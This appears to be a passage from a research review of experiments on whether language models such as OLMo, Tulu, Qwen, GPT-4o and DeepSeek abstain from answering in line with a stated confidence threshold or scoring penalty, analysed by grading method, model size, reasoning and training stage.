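The choice of method can change a score considerably. For the released OLMo 3 model, switching from the grader's coding to the program's lowered the score at a penalty of 3 by 0.27 points per question. The program treated 143 replies in 1,000 as answers where the grader saw abstentions, and only 18% of the model's forced answers to those questions were right. (It also made the opposite switch on 64 replies, which offset some of the loss.)

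When Moon checked 60 replies on which the two methods disagreed, the human-adjudicated labels matched the grader on 86.7% and the program on 10%. The grader is clearly better at recognising a reply that contains no answer. But a rambling reply without an answer isn't necessarily a decision to abstain under the stated rule, and the program's count may be a better measure of those decisions.

The effect of the "I abstain" line doesn't depend on the method of counting abstentions. With the line, the two methods disagreed on only about 0.4% of replies, and both put abstention at around 91%. The grader had already counted hedges as abstentions without the line, so models replacing hedges with explicit abstentions can't explain the jump from 20%. Moon's finding that abstention didn't rise with the threshold when the line was present also held with both methods.

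Counting hedges as abstentions could more easily explain the smaller changes found elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues graded free-text replies with the same template, so some of the abstentions they counted may also have been hedges. If a stricter threshold makes a model hedge more without declining more often, the grader would count more abstentions as the threshold rises, while the program's count would stay flat.

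## Decisions on the same question at different thresholds

Even when every reply is graded correctly, a model's abstention rate can rise steadily while the model contradicts itself on many questions. A stricter test is to follow each question across all the thresholds and count item-level reversals, where the model declines to answer at one threshold but answers at a higher one. In this invented example, two models are asked the same five questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

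| Question | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer, answer, answer | answer, answer, decline |
| 2 | answer, answer, answer | answer, decline, answer |
| 3 | answer, answer, decline | answer, answer, decline |
| 4 | answer, decline, decline | answer, decline, answer |
| 5 | decline, decline, decline | decline, answer, decline |
| Abstention rate | 20%, 40%, 60% | 20%, 40%, 60% |
| Questions with a reversal | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

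The two response curves are identical, but only Model X's decisions are consistent with a fixed confidence in each answer. The test counts each question once, so declining at a 95% threshold and answering at 99% counts the same as declining at 50% and answering at 99%.

### Reversals in open models

Moon ran this test on the 12 open checkpoints, with 1,000 questions and thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints reversed their decisions on 1.4% to 40.1% of the questions, with a mean of 13.5%. The three OLMo 3 checkpoints had the highest rates, at 30% to 40%. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints were all near 8%, and the OLMo 2 checkpoints were at or below 2.5%.

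OLMo 2's low reversal rates are weak evidence of consistency, because a question can show a reversal only if the model declines it at least once, and OLMo 2 rarely declines. The released Tulu 3 model also rarely declines, abstaining on 5% of the questions at the 75% threshold, but it reversed itself on 8.2% across the five thresholds. Its few abstentions therefore seem to have little to do with how strict the threshold is.

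OLMo 3's average abstention rates hide most of its reversals. In Moon's main comparison, the released model's abstention rate fell from 80% to 68%, so it must have switched from abstaining to answering on at least 12% of those questions. Tracking each question in the full set across five thresholds revealed reversals on 40.1%.

With the "I abstain" line, reversals occurred on 0.2% to 7.6% of the questions, with a mean of 2.0%. The models' decisions look much more consistent here, but Moon used the line at only three thresholds, so there were fewer chances for a reversal. The models also declined more than 90% of the questions on average, which left few decisions that could change.

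The reversal rate also depends on how replies are graded. When Moon counted only replies whose first sentence declared an abstention, reversals rose to between 32% and 54% for the OLMo 3 checkpoints and fell to at most 2.3% for the others. Most reversals in the other three families therefore seem to be switches between an answer and a vague reply that never openly declines. OLMo 3, however, did openly decline questions that it answered at stricter thresholds. Replies cut off at the length limit are unlikely to explain this, since the count was based only on first sentences.

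### Why a model might reverse itself

Some decisions may be so close that any change to the prompt reverses them. To test how stable the decisions were, Moon turned on the usual randomness in generation and drew five replies to each of 100 questions at the 75% threshold. The released OLMo 3 model made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions, compared with 67% for SmolLM3, 79% for Tulu 3 and 82% for OLMo 2.

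This much randomness could produce reversals on 44% to 50% of all questions for OLMo 3, slightly more than the 40.1% that Moon found across real thresholds. This estimate treats the five replies as if they had come from five rising thresholds. A random order has no reversal one time in five if one or four of the replies are abstentions, and one time in ten if two or three are. So 80% to 90% of the questions with mixed decisions would show a reversal.

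This suggests that many of OLMo 3's decisions are close enough that a different number in the prompt could flip them. It doesn't prove that chance caused the reversals, because Moon's main runs used greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling. A useful control would be to make an irrelevant change, such as writing 75.0% instead of 75%, and count how many decisions flip.

The checkpoints abstained less on average at the higher threshold. Instability alone also can't explain this, because random flips would leave the average roughly unchanged. The number in the prompt seems to affect these models systematically, though not in the way the rule requires.

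The model's answer may also change between prompts, so that it withholds one answer under one prompt and gives a different answer under another. Exact matching of replies can't show how often this happened, because models that write full sentences often reword the same answer.

A related check suggests that changes in a model's answers between prompts can affect the results. Moon compared the models' abstentions with an equal number selected using the probability each model gave to "True" when asked whether its forced answer was correct. The models' own abstentions lost 6.8 more correct answers per 100. When Moon kept only the questions whose answer stayed the same between two of the prompts, the difference fell to 1.3. Applying the same restriction to the reversal counts would show how many reversals remain.

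Finally, a stricter threshold might raise the model's confidence in the same answer, for example by making it check its work. This seems unlikely to happen on 40% of the questions when the models are recalling a single fact in at most 256 tokens.

Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence stayed steady across penalties. This is some evidence against shifting beliefs, although they tested other models, and stated confidence may partly reflect the decision to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured how much one kind of verbal confidence differed between right and wrong answers, and between questions the model answered and declined. For Gemma 3 on SimpleQA, the decision accounted for about 35% of the variation and correctness for 0.2%, each after setting aside what the other explained. If the same holds for the models Wang and colleagues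 tested, we would expect those models to report steady confidence as long as their decisions stay the same, even if their beliefs change.

### Giving the model its probability of being right

If a model's own confidence is hidden and possibly unstable, an experimenter can tell it the probability that its answer is correct, so that it only has to compare two numbers. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed the model its own forced answer, stated that this answer had a c% chance of being correct, gave the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Moon used seven values of c from 20 to 95 and recorded G(c, t), the probability that the model assigned to giving the answer.

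The responsiveness measure compares thresholds of 50% and 90%. When c is 60, 70, 80 or 85, the model should give the answer at the lower threshold and decline at the higher one. When c is 20 or 40 it should decline at both, and when c is 95 it should answer at both. So

responsiveness = average of [G(c, 50%) − G(c, 90%)] over c = 60, 70, 80, 85, minus the average of the same difference over c = 20, 40, 95.

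A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1 − 0 = 1, and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0. The subtraction removes the effect of any general reluctance to answer that a larger number in the prompt might cause. For example, a model that is 20 percentage points less likely to answer at the 90% threshold, whatever the value of c, scores 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.039). In another version, Moon removed the question and the answer and told the model only that it had a candidate answer to a quiz question. The average rose to 0.182, but this figure comes from a single prompt wording, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints contributed more than half of the total. The other nine averaged about 0.10.

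A low score can exaggerate the failure, because gradual responses also lower it. Moon calculates that a model whose decisions centre on the correct thresholds but change gradually around them could score as little as 0.22, or even 0.05 if the change is very gradual. The table therefore includes the even point, the supplied probability at which each released model was equally likely to answer or abstain. The last column compares the influence of the supplied probability with that of the model's own estimate. A value of 1 means only the supplied probability mattered, and 0.5 means both mattered equally.

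| Released model | Responsiveness, own answer shown | Responsiveness, no question | Even point at 50%, 75%, 90% | Weight on supplied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.093 | 0.155 | 55%, 64%, 68% | 0.92 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.053 | 0.479 | below 20% at all three | 0.52 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.035 | 0.177 | 40%, 55%, 62% | 0.51 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.006 | 0.043 | not meaningful | 0.35 |

OLMo 3 provides the clearest evidence that a model can fail at comparing the supplied probability with the threshold. It relied almost entirely on that probability, yet its even point rose by only 13 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. With a supplied probability of 80%, Moon's fitted curves imply that it would give the answer about 76% of the time at the 50% threshold and 64% at the 90% threshold, whereas the rule requires it to always answer at the lower threshold and never at the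 higher one. Without any rule, its even point was 33%, so introducing a 50% threshold had a larger effect than raising that threshold to 90%.

Tulu 3's result is harder to interpret. If a model ignored the supplied 70% because its own confidence was 95%, it would be correct, given that confidence, to answer at every threshold up to 90%, and it would score 0 on responsiveness. Tulu 3 gave its own estimate about as much weight as the supplied one, and it reported at least 90% confidence in nearly all its forced answers, so its high confidence may account for part of its low score. That would also help explain why Tulu 3 did so much better when there was no question for it to form its own estimate about.

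OLMo 2's choices hardly varied with the supplied probability, so its even point means little. It might have favoured one of the two option letters. Moon presented the options in both orders, so a preference for one letter would not bias the average towards answering or abstaining, but it would still pull responsiveness towards 0.

Two of the additional models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better when shown their own answers, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. Both scores are above the 0.30 that Moon had set in advance as a sign that a model applies the threshold, but they come from only 20 questions and have no uncertainty intervals. When the same models had to decide about their own answers without being given a probability, their abstention rates still barely changed between the 50% and 90% thresholds.

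Moon concludes that responding to a supplied probability did not carry over to ordinary decisions. The three models with the highest responsiveness (Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.29) also had the largest increases in abstention with the "I abstain" line, which suggests that it may have carried over slightly. This evidence is weak because, without the line, Phi-4's abstention rate fell and Qwen3-14B's stayed the same.

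Lacking an estimate of whether an answer is right doesn't seem to fully explain the problem with Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. When Moon asked about a finished answer, Qwen3-14B gave "True" a higher probability for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 88% of the time, and Phi-4 did so 85% of the time. Both models could therefore produce a useful signal of correctness when asked for one. They could also respond to a probability supplied to them, but they didn't combine these abilities when answering a question.

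### A gamble with no question to answer

Wu and colleagues suggest the same explanation for larger models. In their view, models fail to combine three skills: answering the question, estimating confidence, and using expected values to decide. To test the last skill alone, they replaced the question with four identical boxes, one of which held a prize, so the chance of success was plainly 25%. They kept the points from their multiple-choice tests and wrote 100 versions of the prompt, with doors, curtains or playing cards in place of boxes.

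A later version of the study reports refusal rates for three models, so the rates can be compared directly. Each cell lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in that order.

| Points: correct / wrong | Refusals on GPQA | Refusals in the gamble | Right choice in the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 7%, 42%, 6% | 99%, 93%, 98% | refuse |
| +1 / −8 | 6%, 22%, 5% | 100%, 97%, 99% | refuse |
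| +1 / −4 | 4%, 16%, 4% | 100%, 98%, 99% | refuse |
| +4 / −1 | 4%, 6%, 5% | 4%, 2%, 8% | open a box |
| +8 / −1 | 3%, 6%, 3% | 1%, 0%, 5% | open a box |
| +1 / 0 | 1%, 2%, 2% | 0%, 0%, 0% | open a box |

The models refused almost every losing gamble and took almost every good one. But a model could do equally well with a crude rule of opening a box whenever the prize is larger than the penalty. Since the chance of winning never changes, the gamble doesn't test whether a model would respond differently to a 60% chance and an 85% chance. Moon's version without a question varies the probability, so it is a harder test in this respect.

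The models' written reasoning is better evidence that they weren't using the crude rule. Wu and colleagues read 100 replies from each task and found expected-value calculations in 95 of the gambling replies but only 4 of the GPQA replies. The 4 GPQA calculations were all correct. In one reply without a calculation, the model put its confidence at 95% and argued that a penalty of 8 points outweighed the potential gain, although answering would have earned an expected 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points.

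### Splitting the task into steps

If models have the separate skills but don't combine them, dividing the task should help. Wu and colleagues tried this in two ways. A stepwise prompt told the model to answer, state its confidence, and then decide whether to submit the answer, all in one reply. Prompt chaining split these steps into three calls. The first asked only for an answer, and the second asked how confident the model was in it. The third gave the model the answer, the confidence and the points, and asked for the decision.

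The table shows the average scores of the six models, in points per question. Refusing everything scores 0.

| Method | MMLU, penalty 8 | MedQA, penalty 8 | GPQA, penalty 8 | MMLU, penalty 4 | MedQA, penalty 4 | GPQA, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no points | −0.41 | −0.62 | −3.66 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −1.59 |
| Points stated | −0.36 | −0.57 | −3.47 | 0.23 | 0.12 | −1.52 |
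| Three steps in one prompt | −0.39 | −0.60 | −3.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 | −1.67 |
| Three separate calls | 0.01 | −0.16 | −1.31 | 0.32 | 0.22 | −0.94 |

In five of the six columns, the stepwise prompt did slightly worse than simply stating the points. Chaining did better in all six, with gains of 0.09 to 2.16 points. So telling a model which steps to take isn't enough by itself. Kumaran and colleagues also put all the steps in one prompt, and GPT-4o's decisions fit the stated threshold only loosely in their tests, which is consistent with this.

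Even with chaining, all six models still scored below 0 on GPQA at both penalties, so they would have done better to refuse every question. At a penalty of 8, chaining improved Claude 3.5 Haiku's score only from −4.51 to −3.13.

A general increase in refusals could also raise scores at strict settings, but it would lower them at lenient ones. When a correct answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, GPT-4o mini should have refused no questions. Chaining cut its GPQA score at this setting from 32% of the maximum to 14%, about the drop expected from refusing more than half of the questions at random. Some of its gain at strict settings may therefore come from refusing more often regardless of the penalty.

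GPT-4o's refusals depended on the penalty. At the lenient settings, its GPQA score was almost the same with chaining as with the plain prompt, so it probably refused very little. At a penalty of 4, its score implies that it refused at most about 21% of the questions, assuming its refusals were no worse than random. At a penalty of 8, it must have refused at least 41%, since it would have needed that many refusals to score −0.05 even if it refused only questions it would have answered wrongly.

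That is a steep rise for an increase in the threshold from 80% to 89%. It would make sense if GPT-4o often reported a confidence between those two figures, because the correct choice would then change on many questions at once. In that case, the third call would be applying the threshold reasonably well to a confidence score that doesn't distinguish finely between answers.

### What remains tangled together

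These tests show that at least part of the problem is applying the threshold when a question is present. OLMo 3 did this badly even when given the probability, and the larger models that Wu and colleagues tested calculated expected values in the gamble but almost never on GPQA. If poor confidence estimates were the only problem, giving OLMo 3 a probability should have fixed its decisions.

It is less clear why including the question makes the model's decisions worse. Moon's version without a question also removed the model's answer, so the decisions could have improved because the prompt was shorter or because the model had no answer of its own to favor. Showing the model someone else's answer to the same question, with the same supplied probability, would help distinguish these explanations.

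Chaining also changes several things at once. The model chooses its answer before it sees the penalty, rates its confidence in that answer without rereading its reasoning, and then sees that rating as a number in the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that chaining generally produced more accurate answers and better calibrated confidence than the stepwise prompt, except for calibration on MedQA. In a separate comparison on MMLU, leaving the reasoning out of the confidence step improved the final score in 10 of 12 cases. Better use of the threshold therefore can't explain all the gains.

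One could replace the third call with a calculation that compares the stated confidence with L/(1 + L). If the scores stayed the same, the model would be making the comparison correctly, and the remaining losses would come from its answers and stated confidence. If the scores rose, the model would be misapplying the threshold even when that comparison was its only remaining task.

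## Model size, reasoning training and post-training stage

Much of the evidence that models misapply thresholds comes from small open models, so larger models, or models trained to reason before answering, might do better. But models of different ability are hard to compare, because a stronger model can answer more questions correctly and so should abstain less.

The earlier example model, which follows the rule exactly, declines 30%, 50% and 80% of its ten questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Suppose a stronger model has confidence of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 on the same questions. It would decline 10%, 20% and 40%. Both models follow the rule exactly, but the stronger one abstains less at every threshold, and its abstention rate rises less as the threshold increases.

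A low abstention rate or a shallow curve is therefore a fault only if the model's answers are too inaccurate for the stated threshold.

### Larger and smaller open models

Moon tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families. The table gives abstention rates in per cent at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, with and without the "I abstain" line. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers, excluding abstentions, that were right at the 75% threshold without that line, derived from Moon's scores and abstention rates. Responsiveness is the measure described earlier of how well a model applied the threshold to a supplied probability, on a scale from 0 to 1.

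| Model | Abstention, no line | Abstention, with line | Accuracy of answers at 75% | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 5, 6, 5 | 95, 94, 94 | 54% | 0.01 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40, 36, 37 | 97, 98, 98 | 88% | 0.25 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80, 70, 68 | 97, 97, 98 | 56% | 0.09 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66, 67, 66 | 79, 80, 80 | 70% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8, 6, 5 | 90, 91, 89 | 49% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19, 17, 19 | 63, 66, 66 | 60% | 0.46 |

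Without the line, none of the larger models abstained more at the 90% threshold than at 50%. The biggest difference in slope is between the OLMo 3 models. The 7B model's abstention fell by 12 percentage points as the threshold rose, when it should have risen, while the 32B model's stayed level. The 32B model is also a later release, 3.1, so size isn't the only difference. High accuracy doesn't explain why OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 14B didn't abstain more, because 30% to 40% of their answers at the 75% threshold were wrong.

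OLMo 2 is the most interesting pair. Larger models usually know more, which should lead them to abstain less, but the 32B model declined about seven times as many questions as the 7B model. It chose them well. At the 75% threshold, the 7B model got about 51% of all questions right and 44% wrong, while the 32B model got about 56% right and only 8% wrong. (The larger model answered half of the smaller one's 1,000 questions, so the comparison is approximate.)

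OLMo 2 32B was also the only one of 12 models in Moon's comparison whose own decisions scored at least as well as the external rule based on the probability of "True". On the reward scale, it scored 0.833 on its own and 0.826 with the rule, against 0.75 for always abstaining. But its cut-off seems to suit a 75% threshold largely by luck, because it answered about the same share of questions at 90%. If 88% of its answers were still right there, declining everything would have scored slightly better. A larger model can be much better at choosing which questions to decline without adjusting that choice to the stakes.

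With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by 0.6 to 3.4 points in the three larger models and changed it by −0.6 to +0.2 points in the smaller ones. The larger model had the greater increase in all three comparisons, but the differences are tiny and the smaller models had little room to abstain more. Moon ran the 32B models in 8 bits, which saves memory by storing their weights less precisely. Doing the same to OLMo 3 7B changed its abstention by 3.2 points, more than most of these differences.

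The larger models responded more when Moon supplied the probability. Even in that setting, size doesn't explain responsiveness very well, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.29, higher than either 32B model. The larger models' scores are also based on only 20 questions each.

Kumaran and colleagues tested much larger models, but these models come from different families. In the earlier comparison, Gemma 3 27B responded most sharply to the stated threshold and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model least sharply, the opposite of what one would expect if larger models were more responsive.

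However, that ordering is weak evidence that size hurts. Gemma had a specially chosen prompt. DeepSeek was the only model run with random sampling, which makes decisions less consistent and could flatten its curve. DeepSeek's total size is also misleading, because it uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token.

### Larger and smaller commercial models

Wu and colleagues tested six commercial models, two from each of three developers. The developers don't publish the models' sizes, but one model in each pair is more capable and presumably larger.

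Comparing raw gains from stating the penalty would favor weaker models, which make more mistakes and so have more points to save. A fairer measure divides the gain by the points a model loses to wrong answers with the plain prompt. On GPQA at a penalty of 8, GPT-4o scored −3.336 with the plain prompt. If it answered every question, its error rate was (1 + 3.336)/9, or 48%, and it lost 3.85 points per question to wrong answers. Stating the penalty raised its score by 0.126 points, about 3% of that loss.

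| Pair, larger model first | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 2%, 2% | 4%, 1% | 3%, 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Haiku | 2%, 2% | 14%, 1% | 11%, 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Flash | 10%, 2% | 4%, 4% | 7%, 2% |

The larger model saved a greater share in seven of the nine comparisons and trailed by less than half a percentage point in the other two. This is some evidence that more capable models make better use of a stated penalty. However, most of the advantage comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Sonnet's gains depended heavily on the wording.

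Even the best result in the table leaves 86% of the loss in place. Wu and colleagues also found that larger models didn't consistently calculate expected values more often when a single prompt stated the points. Mohamadi and colleagues report that abstention stayed nearly flat across model sizes, although GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat were partial exceptions on GPQA.

Separating the steps into three calls helped the larger model more in two of the pairs. On GPQA at a penalty of 8, it cut the loss by 85% for GPT-4o and 71% for GPT-4o mini, and by 72% for Sonnet and 31% for Haiku. For Gemini, it helped the smaller model more, cutting the loss by 60% for Flash and 24% for Pro. A more capable model evidently doesn't always make better decisions, even with the steps separated.

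### Reasoning before answering

Models that write out their reasoning have more opportunity to estimate their confidence and compare it with the threshold. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on HLE, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored better with reasoning than without it at penalties of 10 and above, but its policy consistency was lower with reasoning (11.9%) than without it (18.1%).

The higher score seems to come from better answers. If a model answers every question, its score divided by 1 + L is its accuracy minus the threshold:

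(accuracy − L × (1 − accuracy))/(1 + L) = accuracy − L/(1 + L).

On this scale, the difference in score between two models that always answer therefore equals their difference in accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't tabulate accuracy, but their calibration figures provide an estimate. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For a model that is overconfident in every group, accuracy equals average confidence minus that error.

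| DeepSeek-V3.2 on HLE | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Implied accuracy | Score divided by 1 + L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 0.847 | 0.741 | 0.106 | −0.795 |
| With reasoning | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.287 | −0.610 |

The implied accuracy rises by 0.181 and the score by 0.185. The score gain is about what one would expect if DeepSeek had solved more problems but abstained no more often. More abstention would have been well justified, since even with reasoning DeepSeek was wrong about 70% of the time.

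Reasoning also made DeepSeek's stated confidence a better signal for deciding when to abstain, though the model barely used it. Wang and colleagues discarded answers starting with the least confident and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers over every cut-off. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this average would roughly equal the model's overall accuracy. It was 0.133 without reasoning, only slightly above the implied accuracy of 0.106, but 0.429 with reasoning, well above the implied accuracy of 0.287.

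Policy consistency dropped because DeepSeek's confidence became more realistic with reasoning while its decisions stayed much the same, so the two matched less often. DeepSeek-V3.2 can run with or without its thinking mode, so the comparison tests the effect of reasoning while answering more than the effect of reasoning training.

Wu and colleagues tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on GPQA. The table gives their scores in points per question.

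| Method | o3-mini, penalty 8 | o3-mini, penalty 4 | DeepSeek-R1, penalty 8 | DeepSeek-R1, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no points | −1.69 | −0.50 | −1.68 | −0.49 |
| Points stated | −1.74 | −0.54 | −1.41 | −0.47 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −1.94 | −2.74 | −1.68 | −2.72 |
| Three separate calls | −0.52 | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.17 |

With the plain prompt, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 each got about 30% of the questions wrong, fewer than any of the six regular models. Stating the points made o3-mini slightly worse at both penalties and helped DeepSeek-R1 noticeably only at a penalty of 8. R1 would have gained the same 0.27 points by answering 3% more of the questions correctly. Both reasoning models ran with random sampling, so variation between runs could explain much of R1's gain.

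Separate calls raised both models' scores a lot, as they had for the regular models, but all four scores remained below 0. The stepwise scores at a penalty of 4 look wrong. A model would score about −2.7 only if it got at least two thirds of the questions wrong, yet the scores for the same prompt at a penalty of 8 imply that at most one third were wrong. An error in extracting the answers, or a misprint, seems more likely than such a large drop in accuracy.

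Mohamadi and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner as reasoning-tuned and found them among the models least responsive to the penalty. Their accuracy sometimes fell at higher penalties. The paper gives figures for increases in abstention on GPQA for two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat, and neither is in the reasoning-tuned group. Greater accuracy can't justify the flat abstention curves at a penalty of 100, because none of the models came close to 99% accuracy on GPQA.

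Mohamadi and colleagues blame reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that developers haven't documented the reward functions behind frontier reasoning models. Their comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the models differ in many other ways.

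### Two OLMo models trained to reason

Open models make it easier to see how a reasoning model differs from related models. Moon tested OLMo 3 Think, which writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, and RL-Zero General, which the Allen Institute trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Moon compared them with OLMo 3 Instruct, the released 7B model from the earlier experiments. Moon counted a reply as an abstention if it reached the length limit before the reasoning ended, so the table shows those replies separately. It gives all rates in per cent, first with no rule and then at thresholds of 75% and 90%.

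| Model | Questions | All abstentions | Unfinished replies | Finished abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think | 100 | 21, 35, 38 | 18, 17, 22 | 3, 18, 16 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | Same 100 | 11, 69, 73 | Not listed | Not listed |
| RL-Zero General | 200 | 18, 20, 16 | 1, 1, 1 | 17, 19, 15 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | Same 200 | 14, 70, 72 | Not listed | Not listed |

Think's total abstention rose by 3 points between the two thresholds, but unfinished replies accounted for all of the rise. Among finished replies, abstention fell from 18% to 16%, a difference of two questions. The accuracy of Think's answers was about 58% at both thresholds, so more abstention was clearly warranted at 90%. Because there were only 100 questions, Moon's 95% interval for the overall change is wide (−6 to +12 points), and a modest real increase is possible.

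Stating the rule at all had a much smaller effect on Think than on Instruct, and almost none on RL-Zero. This fits the idea that reasoning training makes a model less likely to abstain. But Instruct also went through reinforcement learning, and the three models' training differed overall, so the results can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. RL-Zero's rates are especially uncertain because they depend heavily on how abstentions are counted.

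Reasoning may also weaken a common external signal of confidence. Moon checked whether the probabilities a model gave to the words of its final answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For the base model's short answers, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time. The figure was 45% for Think and 55% for RL-Zero, close to the 50% expected by chance. One likely reason is that once a model has settled on an answer in its reasoning, it gives very high probability to the words of that answer, whether or not the answer is true.

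Some reasoning models do respond to thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 both reason before answering, and they were among the four frontier models whose abstention generally rose with the threshold in the test by Kalai and colleagues. Reasoning models can also differ greatly from each other when the prompt states no penalty, as GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, both from OpenAI, did on SimpleQA. All of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

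### Unanswerable questions are a different test

Some of the evidence against reasoning training comes from questions with no correct answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench*, which tests whether models decline questions they can't answer. Mohamadi and colleagues cite it as evidence that reasoning models often commit to a definite answer even when their reasoning expresses uncertainty, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can reduce abstention.

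This bears on how readily models abstain, but it doesn't measure their response to a penalty. Suppose someone asks how old the mayor is without naming the town. Any specific answer is almost certain to be wrong, so a model should decline at practically every penalty. On a test made only of such questions, the ideal abstention rate stays at nearly 100% as the penalty rises. A stated penalty matters only when the chance of being right is neither close to zero nor close to 100%.

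A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. A model that declined every unanswerable question and answered all the rest would abstain correctly throughout AbstentionBench, but its abstention rate would not change with the threshold. Another model might be 80% confident in its guesses about unanswerable questions. It would wrongly answer them by default, but would decline them at a 90% threshold if it answered only when its confidence met the threshold.

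Failures on the two tests could still have the same cause, since a model that has learned always to produce an answer would fail both. A finding that reasoning training worsens performance on unanswerable questions is therefore a reason to suspect that reasoning-trained models do not abstain more as the penalty rises, but only an experiment that varies the penalty can show whether this is true.

### From supervised training to the released model

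After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in several stages. It learns to imitate example replies in supervised fine-tuning, then to prefer the better of two replies in preference optimisation. Three of the four recipes in Moon's study end with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In the fourth, SmolLM3, the released model is instead a merge of checkpoints.

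The next table gives results for the supervised, preference-tuned and released versions, in that order. Abstention and scores are for the 75% threshold without the "I abstain" line. Scores are in points per question at the matching penalty of 3. The last column gives the share of questions with an item-level reversal across five thresholds.

| Recipe | Abstention | Score | Responsiveness to the threshold | Reversals |
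|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 48%, 70%, 70% | −0.79, −0.28, −0.23 | 0.037, 0.085, 0.093 | 30%, 37%, 40% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5%, 6%, 5% | −0.58, −0.42, −0.48 | 0.030, 0.048, 0.053 | 9%, 9%, 8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3%, 3%, 5% | −0.92, −0.80, −0.80 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.006 | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7%, 12%, 10% | −1.08, −0.94, −0.88 | 0.022, 0.027, 0.035 | 8%, 8%, 8% |

Scores improved from the supervised to the preference-tuned checkpoint in all four recipes, by far the most for OLMo 3. The preference-tuned OLMo 3 declined an extra 22% of questions. Declining that many at random would have raised its score from −0.79 to about −0.46, which is about two thirds of its gain. The rest came from greater accuracy on the questions it still answered. The improvement therefore isn't good evidence that OLMo 3 learned to follow the threshold, and its decisions also became less consistent across thresholds.

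When Moon supplied the probability of being right, responsiveness to the threshold rose at every stage in all four recipes, but the average only went from 0.02 to 0.05 out of a possible 1. The last stage added almost nothing. Later training seems to have helped models a little to compare the probability with the threshold, without making them reliable at it.

An even earlier SmolLM3 checkpoint, from before supervised fine-tuning, shows that comparisons between training stages can easily mislead. It scored +0.16 at the 75% threshold, better than any checkpoint in the table, and got 90% of its graded answers right. But 99% of its replies hit the length limit, and the grader counted many of them as abstentions because they never reached an answer. Its abstention rate was 72% at the 50% threshold and 73% at the 90% threshold. After supervised fine-tuning taught the model to answer in the expected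 format, its score fell to −1.08.

### Sharper probabilities after preference training

Moon also measured overconfidence on 500 multiple-choice questions, defined as the average probability a model gave its chosen option minus its accuracy. This gap grew in all four recipes between the supervised and preference-tuned checkpoints, by an average of 0.093 (95% interval 0.084 to 0.101). Accuracy hardly changed, so the gap grew mostly because the models became more confident.

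The change seems to make the probabilities more extreme in general. Moon fitted the temperature needed to calibrate each checkpoint. A higher temperature means that the original probabilities were more extreme. The fitted temperature rose in every recipe, for example from 2.19 to 3.57 for OLMo 3 and from 1.49 to 2.66 for OLMo 2. After this adjustment, calibration error differed little between the stages, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

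Sharpening could greatly affect when a model abstains if the model compares its raw probability with the stated threshold. Suppose a supervised model gives 60% to one option and splits the rest equally among the other three. If preference training multiplied the differences between the model's internal scores by 1.5, about the smallest increase in sharpness that the fitted temperatures imply, the 60% would rise to 76%. At a 75% threshold, the model would decline the question before preference training and answer it afterwards, even though its answer would be no more likely to be right.

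If the models decided this way, preference training should have made them answer more often. But on the short factual questions, abstention stayed about the same for OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 and rose for OLMo 3 and SmolLM3. This suggests that the probabilities on multiple-choice questions have little to do with the decision to abstain. However, the two measurements use different questions and formats, so sharpening could still have reduced abstention while some other effect of the training increased it.

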